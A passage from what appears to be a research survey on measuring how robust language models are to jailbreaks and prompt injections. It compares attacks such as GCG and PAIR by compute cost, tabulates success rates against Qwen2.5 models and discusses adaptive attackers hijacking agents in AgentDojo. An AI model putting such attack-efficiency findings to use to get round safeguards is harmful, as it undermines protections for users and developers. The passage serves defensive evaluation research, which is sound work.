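*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an attacker's effort in arithmetic operations rather than attempts, because one attempt can take a hundred times as much computation as another. Running a model with N parameters on a text of L tokens takes about 2NL operations. The total includes the operations used to run the target, any attacker model and the judge. A step of GCG, the gradient-guided search, takes the equivalent of about 131 runs of the target just to choose a token, whereas a ready-made template needs only the run that produces the answer.

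Plotting the success rate against this total gives a risk-compute curve. One way to summarise the curve is the average compute per request at which half of the requests have succeeded. The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, for jailbreaks of three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. PAIR is the method in which one language model refines prompts against another.

| Model size (parameters) | PAIR success within 10 steps (%) | PAIR compute to 50% | GCG success within 10 steps (%) | GCG compute to 50% |
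|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99 | 15.5 | 99 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 97 | 33.9 | 81 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 97 | 38.9 | 73 | 399.7 |

PAIR succeeds almost equally often against the smallest and largest models, but breaking the largest takes 2.5 times as much compute. With GCG, it takes 20 times as much. Most of the increase for GCG comes from the model's size and has little to do with robustness. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much arithmetic, and the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as many runs. Compute is a useful measure for someone who attacks a model on their own hardware. It is less useful for a commercial model, where the attacker pays per query and risks losing the account.

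The same experiments show why a test should include several attacks. Extra safety training on the small model Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A researcher who used only one of these attacks could have concluded that the training made the model more robust or less robust, depending on the attack.

Compute also leaves out the human work behind an attack, such as the months that UK AISI spent developing its search against Constitutional Classifiers.

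### Are these problems becoming too vague to measure?

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the move from images to language models has made the field's problems harder in every respect. An attacker on an image classifier has a clear goal and a fixed limit on how much the image can change, whereas a jailbreaker may write anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Gradients are also a poor guide to the worst-case text. A defence that used the test's own judge as a filter would get a perfect score by definition. Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

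The gains of 2026 are evidence against that forecast, at least for injections. SecPO held up far better than Meta-SecAlign against a genetic search that used the same attacker model and number of attempts as the study by Nasr and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 also resisted Shade's attacks much better than Opus 4.8 did in the same scenarios.

Researchers could measure these gains partly because an injection often has a precise goal that a program can check. Rando and colleagues recommend working on well-defined problems like this. Jailbreaks are closer to the hard-to-evaluate problems they describe, since most jailbreak success rates still depend on a judge.

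Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. That argument doesn't apply to prompt injections, where the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it.

The most informative tests of agents so far use a goal that a program can check and an attacker that learns from its failures, and they report how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. They should also report utility, which neither the IPI comparison nor the swarm study does.

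Rando and colleagues' case about evaluation has become stronger. AutoAttack lets anyone run the same strong test on an image classifier, but agents have no equivalent. Kurakin and colleagues say that most developers of adaptive attackers don't release them, for fear of misuse. The only open-source one they could run hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, so an outsider with that tool would have judged the model almost unbreakable. Kurakin and colleagues' own strongest attacker succeeded in 99 of 100, though it faced the same model without its outside defences and aimed for harmless actions.
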